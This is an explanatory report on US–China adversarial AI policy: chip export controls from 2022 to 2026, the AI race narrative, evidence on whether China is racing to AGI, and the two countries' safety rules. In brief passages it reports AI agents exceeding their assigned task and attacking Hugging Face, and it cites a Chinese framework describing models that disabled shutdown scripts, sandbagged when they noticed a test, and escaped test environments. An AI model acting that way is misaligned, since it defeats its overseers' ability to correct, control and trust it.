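# Risks of adversarial AI policy between states

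## What adversarial AI policy is and which measures states have taken

Adversarial AI policy is the set of measures a government uses to try to keep its country's lead in artificial intelligence (AI) or to hold back a rival state. A lead is how far one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's, usually measured in months. Most examples come from the United States and China, because companies there build most of the strongest systems. The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and since 2025 it has openly described its goal as winning a race. Supporters of such measures think that a lead gives its holder time to make AI safe, and that trusting a rival could be the worse mistake. Opponents think the measures provoke the rival, raise the chance of a crisis and harm the prospects for agreement on dangers that both countries face. The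 word "adversarial" describes only a policy's aim and doesn't imply that the policy is wrong.

### Three kinds of measure

The most familiar kind of adversarial AI policy is denial, in which a government tries to keep its rival from getting what it needs to develop AI, first chips and then the machines that make them. A government can also bar its investors from investing in the rival's AI companies, or block the export of its best models' weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone with enough chips run a copy).

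A government can also speed up its own companies by removing rules. This is adversarial only when the reason is competition with a rival state, as it often is in the United States. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes how industry and national-security figures used the race narrative, the claim that states are in a contest for AI that one of them will win decisively, to resist antitrust and privacy rules for large technology companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. It also reports that in 2024 opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing told voters it would hand China the lead. Both sources are critical of the industry, but lobbyists' selfish use of the race narrative doesn't show that it is false.

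A government binds third countries by getting them to build on its chips, cloud services, models and standards, so that switching to the rival's products later would cost them a great deal. As the Trump administration's AI czar, David Sacks said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer.

Denial and binding conflict. When an American company sells chips to a Chinese one, the sale adds to China's computing power but also keeps Chinese developers writing software for American hardware. Since 2025, much of the American debate about chips has been over which effect matters more.

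### Compute and the security dilemma

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is the easiest input for a state to restrict, because ideas and data are easy to copy while chips have to be manufactured and shipped. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. The United States can restrict what those foreign factories sell because they depend on American software and tools, and American law covers some foreign goods made with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the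 rule that began the present chip controls, added two new provisions that extend this coverage, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. The controls are imperfect, since smugglers can move chips and a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre.

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. The international relations scholar John Herz coined the term in 1950. No government can be certain of another's intentions, and no authority stands above them both, so a defensive build-up can look like preparation for an attack. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is sharpest when states cannot tell offensive measures from defensive ones and when attack has the advantage over defence. The first condition applies to AI, because the same chips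 can serve a hospital or a missile programme. In 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security complained that China's policy of joining civilian and military research made it harder to tell which items served military ends. A Chinese official could make a similar complaint about American AI companies with Pentagon contracts. The security dilemma describes states that want security and misread each other, so it does not explain cases where one state is bent on aggression.

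### The American measures, 2022 to 2026

Export controls are legal limits on selling listed goods or technology to a foreign country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the American controls on chips. Its 2022 rule, which took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October, required sellers to get a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or specified machines for making advanced chips. The Bureau would review most applications with a presumption of denial. Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese plant produce such chips. The Bureau applied a more lenient, case-by-case review to chip-making equipment for plants in China that belonged to American or allied companies.

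The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons for the rule. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens, and it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for such uses. Transformer describes another motive: some people around the Biden administration believed that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as able as people at most cognitive work) would gain irreversible dominance. The evidence for that motive is weaker, since it comes from essays by people in the same circles and from journalists' background conversations. The two motives are compatible, and either would make the rule a measure to hold a rival back.

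Since 17 November 2023 the licence requirement has also applied to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever their subsidiaries operate. Without this extension, a Chinese company could have avoided the requirement by taking delivery abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau had to confirm the extension on 31 May 2026, because the fate of a later rule had left companies unsure.

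That later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, was the most sweeping of all and covered chip exports to the whole world. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists 18 exempt allies, caps on exports to about 120 countries, and a ban for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights.

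The rule had more than one aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited American technological leadership, but also the danger that a capable model could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, a concern that applies to terrorists as much as to the Chinese government. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on building a "trusted technological ecosystem" with partner countries. The rule was thus meant to tie partners to the United States as well as deny rivals access to the technology. Nvidia objected that it would squander the American advantage and do nothing for security.

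The rule never took effect in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the decision on the grounds that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The administration still pursued denial, and on the same day it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

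GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits the government for Congress, found on 12 May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The diffusion rule therefore formally remained law, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised its clients. Officials had meanwhile drafted and then dropped a replacement that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

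The Trump administration set out its own strategy in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is headed "Winning the Race", and its introduction begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to the government's *AI Action Plan* web page, the race matters because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. The plan relies mostly on deregulation and binding. Transformer lists the removal of regulatory barriers, faster approval of infrastructure, pressure against US states' AI laws and more government purchasing. One executive order of 23 July 2025 promotes the export of the American AI technology stack, and another speeds up permits for data centres.

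Selling chips to China can look sensible if victory means that the world runs on American technology. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip in return for a 25% fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026). The United States had spent three years keeping chips of the H200's generation out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the decision on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that fall below a limit on memory bandwidth and have a "total processing performance" of less than 21,000, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

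The conditions show what the administration still feared. An exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what the company ships to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.

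The Bureau of Industry and Security said such conditions would keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Sacks went further, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

The United States approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but China restricted imports of them, and about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason.

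By then the administration had moved back towards denial. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released a rule on remote access to chips in rented data centres, which took effect three days later. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a large change in policy, because the Bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives a company with headquarters in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) calculates that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Frontier developers train on far more than that, so the threshold should catch any serious attempt to train a leading model on rented chips, provided the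 data centre knows who its customer is.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain American-linked or preapproved buyers. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). American policy at the end of 2026 is therefore stricter than under Biden about Chinese use of chips abroad, but looser about the weights of American models.

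### China's plans

China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The AI+ initiative of 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy, industry by industry, and according to Transformer, it does not mention AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, includes a cautious line about exploring paths towards general AI. The 2017 goal best fits the definition of adversarial policy, because leading means being ahead of other countries.

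### From a belief to lost cooperation

Critics of adversarial policy fear that officials will act on a belief about a rival and start an escalation. For example, officials who believe the rival's companies are racing to AGI and will skip safety tests might cut off its chip supply or drop their own safety rules. The rival would then respond with restrictions or a crash programme. Tension would rise, and each government would read the other's next move in the worst light. Cooperation would become harder, including the talks and inspections that could have shown either side whether the original belief was true.

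Parts of this are easy to see in the record. The day after the Bureau released its remote-access rule, The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures, without naming any. But any of the steps can fail. The belief may be correct. The rival might have done the same thing anyway. China set its 2030 goal five years before the first of these chip controls, so the controls cannot have caused it. A policy may also slow the rival more than the rival's response harms the state that adopted it. Governments also talk during disputes. Trump and Xi had a meeting scheduled for 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect.

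## The argument for keeping a lead, and whether China is racing

Much of American adversarial AI policy depends on a belief about China: that it is racing to build AGI and would handle it less carefully than American companies would. People who hold this belief seldom write out every step, but their argument for keeping a lead goes roughly like this:

1. The first state to build very advanced AI may gain decisive power over the others.
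2. China is racing to be that state.
3. China has weaker safeguards, meaning the laws, tests, company practices and technical limits that reduce the harm an AI system can do.
4. If American companies hold back, the less careful side will therefore get the technology first.
5. If they stay well ahead, they can spend part of their lead on making AI safe before China catches up.

By this argument, the United States should protect its lead and refuse any restraint that would end it. Someone who fears an AI disaster can accept this as readily as someone who wants American dominance.

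### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI would soon speed up AI research, causing an "intelligence explosion" that could give one country a decisive military advantage. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI. He wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and expand the power supply.

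Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead for safety. A country comfortably ahead, he argued, could give up some of its lead to do extra work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this plan leaves out the hard parts. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) without attacking first. Washington would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its terms, or overthrow it, without unbearable losses. American leaders would also have to want to use the lead to improve safety rather than to get further ahead. This last assumption looks weak at present. Arbel and Tokson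 (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related case for what he called an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He credited the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then turn to liberal democracy and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. An official in Beijing could hardly see this as purely defensive, since it aims to change how other countries are governed.

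Amodei has since moved towards caution. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

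His plan has three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Amodei still opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he still wants restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment. In 2024 he wanted the allies to use their lead to scale up quickly, but by 2026 he wanted them to use it to slow down. The length of the lead limits how long democracies can do so, as *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) also notes. The plan therefore depends heavily on that length, which nobody knows well. If the safety work needs two years and the American lead is six months, either the slowdown ends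 early or China has to join it.

President Trump also believes the stakes are decisive, but he rejected Amodei's proposal, which tried to combine a slowdown with a guaranteed American lead, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei's essay of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance.

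Some critics doubt that a lead would be worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how large the lead would be, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

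Arbel and Tokson argue that leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors could still see that the approach succeeded, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography have lasted for decades, but attribute this to industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how that rivals can't easily copy.

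The best reply is that AI may start to improve itself, so that a lead of a few months grows into a huge one. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. The two sides disagree about how fast AI would improve itself, and the history of other technologies can't settle the question. If Arbel and Tokson are right, though, a Chinese lead would also be temporary, and the United States would have less to fear from losing its own.

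### How the argument enters policy

Companies and officials have used the argument since at least 2018, often against a particular rule. Mark Zuckerberg gave his warning about China and facial recognition while senators worried about privacy were questioning him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

The campaign against SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety-testing bill, was more direct. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large technology investments, paid for a website that repeated the warning about China and urged Californians to contact their representatives. Governor Gavin Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing the bill, so it is hard to say how much the warning mattered.

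On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting on AI companies. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day. David Sacks said the release proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks assumed that Chinese companies had no comparable burden. But Baidu demonstrated its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then had to wait months for a government licence before offering it to the public, according to *Is China racing to AGI?* (2025), from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

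The argument has spread well beyond a few companies. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Both parties treated the race as a fact at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where the Republican Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Lobbyists also used the race that year to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

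OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration for its AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and brings it into every proposal. The company cited competition with China in asking for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Some of these requests are plausibly connected to national power. The copyright request would also save OpenAI a lot of money, regardless of competition with China.

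Anthropic and Nvidia both treat AI as a race, but they want opposite policies on chip exports. Tarun Chhabra worked on the original chip controls as a technology adviser in the Biden White House before he joined Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap, and that Biden had not acted decisively or quickly enough. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's position suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want to buy them.

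### Why officials might overestimate the threat

Secrecy is one reason states may misjudge whether a rival is racing, because governments and companies hide some of their most advanced work and outsiders can't rule out a secret programme. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Officials who look for such a project and find nothing may still decide that China has hidden it well. American politicians made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist.

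People also tend to assume that a rival thinks as they do. The common view in Washington and Silicon Valley is that AGI will come from adding computing power to language models, so any large Chinese investment in AI can look like an attempt at AGI. Chinese scientists hold more varied views. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies whose benefits come from wide use. Western critics of the race can make the same mistake by assuming that Chinese leaders share their dislike of it.

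The third problem is that some of the people who warn about China profit from the warning. The main study of this, and the source of much of the material in Transformer's article, is *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how technology companies used the race to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases, studied by the political scientist Jack Snyder, in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. Such groups have a political advantage because each gains a great deal from the policy, while its cost to any single taxpayer is small. They also know more about the subject than the public does, so few people can correct them.

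Several participants in the AI debate could profit from the policies they recommend. Palantir and Scale AI called for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China while winning large defence contracts. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion. Even Amodei's call to slow down is open to suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed that the industry limit its own speed, but allows that his concern may be genuine.

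An interested party can still be right, and Aschenbrenner may have invested in chips because he believed what he had written. But a financial interest changes how much weight officials should give to a claim they can't check. They can partly check the claim that China is racing, because China publishes its plans and its companies publish a good deal about their spending and models.

### Is China racing to AGI?

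China is competing in AI. In 2018, the year after the government set its goal for 2030, Xi Jinping ordered the country to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". But the argument for keeping a lead depends on the more specific claim that China is trying to build AGI before the United States does because it expects the first country to gain lasting dominance.

Official documents give little support to the claim that China is racing to build AGI. China's most detailed plan for AI, the AI+ initiative, leaves out AGI. The Five-Year Plan includes a cautious commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which may be even weaker than it sounds in English because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or simply general-purpose AI. When the Politburo first used the term, in the spring of 2023, American readers could take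 it as the start of a race. A couple of months later the party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained it as AI that can do many tasks, in contrast to specialised systems, and said it was at an early stage.

Spending figures support the same conclusion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* put the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced for 2026 at $650 billion. Chinese sums are much smaller, as the comparisons below from ChinaTalk and Transformer show, though most of these comparisons date from early 2025.

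| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Alibaba: $52.4 billion for cloud and AI hardware over three years | Amazon: $77.8 billion of investment in 2024 alone |
| Bank of China: $140 billion for the whole AI industry over five years | Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project: an intended $100 billion a year |
| Zhipu: about $2 billion from all its investors, including its share listing | Microsoft: $13 billion in OpenAI |
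| Industry ministry's "AGI" projects: data centres with 1,024 chips | Private companies: clusters of 100,000 chips |

China's low spending could reflect American export controls, which restrict the chips its companies can buy, rather than a lack of ambition. ChinaTalk responds that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that their owners scattered them among small data centres and left many underused. A government trying to race would presumably have brought them together. Transformer likewise finds no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute.

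China's restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are stronger evidence, because the United States had allowed the sale. According to Brookings, Beijing wanted to favour its own chip industry. A government that believed AGI was near and decisive would probably have bought every good chip on offer. China may be giving up speed now to be free of American suppliers later, which makes much more sense in a long contest than in a race that could end in two or three years.

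Ó hÉigeartaigh goes furthest in rejecting the claim that China is racing. In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. He and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent.

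Much of the argument that China isn't racing comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, so their articles aren't independent confirmation of each other. ChinaTalk and Brookings separately reached similar but milder conclusions. ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic and judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about the government. It also warned that its evidence came from early 2025 and could become outdated.

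The best evidence that China is racing to build AGI comes from its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI the company's ultimate goal. He makes a commercial case for it, arguing that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, wants to "lead the world".

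Sceptics sometimes underrate these statements. American companies also began pursuing AGI without a government plan, so the lack of one in Beijing doesn't show that nobody in China is trying. But no Chinese developer has had anything like OpenAI's funding, and Liang has complained that Chinese investors want quick returns. State backing could close some of that gap, and the state has shown interest. Liang had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of R1's success. But in the report that followed, the government promised wider use of AI models and "AI-enabled phones and computers", and announced no AGI project.

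Some of China's behaviour looks like preparation for a strategic contest, though it may have other explanations. Reuters reported in 2025 that China had told its leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". China also has a strong military interest in AI, which was the main reason the American government gave for its chip controls in 2022. But a state can want better targeting and faster military decisions without believing in AGI, and it can tell its experts not to travel because it fears they will be detained or recruited. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Most of China's leading models are open-weight, meaning that their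 developers publish the weights, and a country would be unlikely to allow that if it expected the technology to give it sole command of the world.

The more recent signs are mixed. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. But they also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that Chinese figures had begun to talk about superintelligence. The Global Times attack on Amodei's essay in September 2026 shows resentment at American dominance, but not a plan to reach AGI first. On the evidence so far, several Chinese companies want AGI, while the Chinese government wants a strong AI industry and independence from American technology.

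Even if China is not racing, a weaker form of the argument for keeping a lead can hold. Chinese developers might stay a few months behind the Americans without any national plan to overtake them. Brookings reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute, and that copying from American models may explain part of that success. If the United States stopped AI development for several years, a follower that close could pass it. This is a good reason not to stop alone for years, but a much weaker reason to reject safety tests that take weeks, as opponents of SB 1047 did by invoking China.

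### What would show a change, and how the race could become real

ChinaTalk suggests watching for a sudden concentration of resources by the government or major investors, together with a change of tone in public. Several developments would fit that description:

- the state gathers scattered chips into a few very large clusters under one project;
- Beijing lifts its limits on imports of American chips and buys as many as it can;
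- the leading developers stop publishing their best models and technical reports;
- party newspapers begin to describe AGI as a decisive source of national power, with a date attached.

No single sign would settle whether China is racing. A company might stop publishing its models in order to charge for them, and Beijing might buy more chips because its own factories had fallen behind. A large cluster combined with new secrecy would be harder to explain innocently. The buildings and power supply for such a cluster would be difficult to hide, so foreign governments would have some chance of noticing it even if the official documents stayed the same.

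American policy could bring about such a change. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Chinese leaders who doubt that AGI is near can see American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it and American officials restrict chips to keep China from getting there first. They may conclude that the Americans know something, or that they can't take the risk of being wrong, particularly after reading Aschenbrenner or Amodei on what the winner should do with its power. China would then start the programme that Americans had feared, and the Americans would take it as proof that they had been right.

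Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry from a collection of essays that Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project published in 2026. There is a little direct evidence of the effect. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

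This is one remark at one meeting, and it concerns the standing of Chinese safety advocates and gives no sign of a new AGI programme. American politicians and companies had by then been talking about a race for eight years, and Beijing had mostly responded by building up its own chip industry. This talk has therefore been slow to draw China into a race for AGI, perhaps because many of China's advisers still don't believe that AGI is close. A dramatic advance by an American company could change their minds faster than statements from the US government.

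## Which safeguards China and the United States have

The argument for keeping a lead depends on the assumption that China would handle advanced AI less carefully than the United States. Some Americans go further and assume that China has no safeguards at all. In a 2025 op-ed for Time, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse describes their reasoning as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" Tse, who founded Concordia AI, an AI safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, thinks the premise is false. He points out that Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks at a Politburo study session in April 2025, that China's national emergency plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, and that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products from the market.

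This is enough to refute the claim that China has no safeguards. It is less useful for judging whether those safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, since a regulator can remove a product for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as pornography or missing paperwork. A fair comparison has to separate what the law requires, what developers do and how their models behave in tests, because a country can do well on one and badly on another. China has far more binding national rules than the United States. American companies publish more about catastrophic risks, and their models usually resist misuse better. Neither country has a national law that forbids developers from releasing a model whose capabilities are too dangerous.

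### China's binding rules

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China and leave out research and companies' internal use. If a service could influence public opinion, as almost any general chatbot could, the company has to file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. A filing goes roughly like this:

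1. The company checks its training data for illegal content and assesses its model against a technical standard.
2. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of output the service offers, and puts them to the model. It has to update the bank at least once a month.
3. It sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, which also questions the model.
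4. The central CAC reviews the case and, if it is satisfied, adds the model to a public register.

Under the 2024 version of the technical requirements, at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. It could refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of permitted questions, so a company couldn't pass by making a chatbot that refused everything.

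The questions have to cover 31 risks, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. Violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability", come first, but the list also includes risks familiar to any foreign regulator, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, describes Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. When Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) named none and praised the government's work instead.

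Critics conclude that much of what China calls AI safety is political control. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) likewise describes political requirements as increasingly part of China's technical standards for generative AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) explains that, because of this, readers of a Chinese policy document sometimes can't tell whether the term refers to human control over AI or the policing of content.

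A test built for censorship still gives the state some useful powers, though the critics are right about the priorities. The CAC knows which companies offer chatbots, can make them test a model before launch and can delay the launch if it is not satisfied. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The same officials could one day add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks to the filing, but for now a model can pass without anyone checking whether it could help design a pathogen.

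China has since added other rules. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's data. Rules that took effect in July 2026 cover human-like services, including chatbots that act as friends or partners. Children may no longer have an AI partner, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls China's AI rules as a whole the most extensive and detailed in the world. He adds that they didn't dramatically slow innovation.

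Chinese officials have also begun to address AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A policy that the CAC and two other agencies issued in May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users are to keep the final say over decisions. The Standard reports that China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Tse believes would be the first in the world. By contrast, the AI clause in a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

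### China's safety framework and the dangers it lists

China's fullest official treatment of catastrophic risk is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, published it in September 2024 and has revised it every year since. The 2024 version said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called that version a useful guide to how Chinese policy advisers think and a possible preview of technical standards or regulations.

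TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further and describes things that models have already done. Its examples include a model that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse because they had noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems. According to the preface, AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and people need to watch whether its development will outrun human control. Nearly all of these examples and concerns would be familiar to an American safety researcher.

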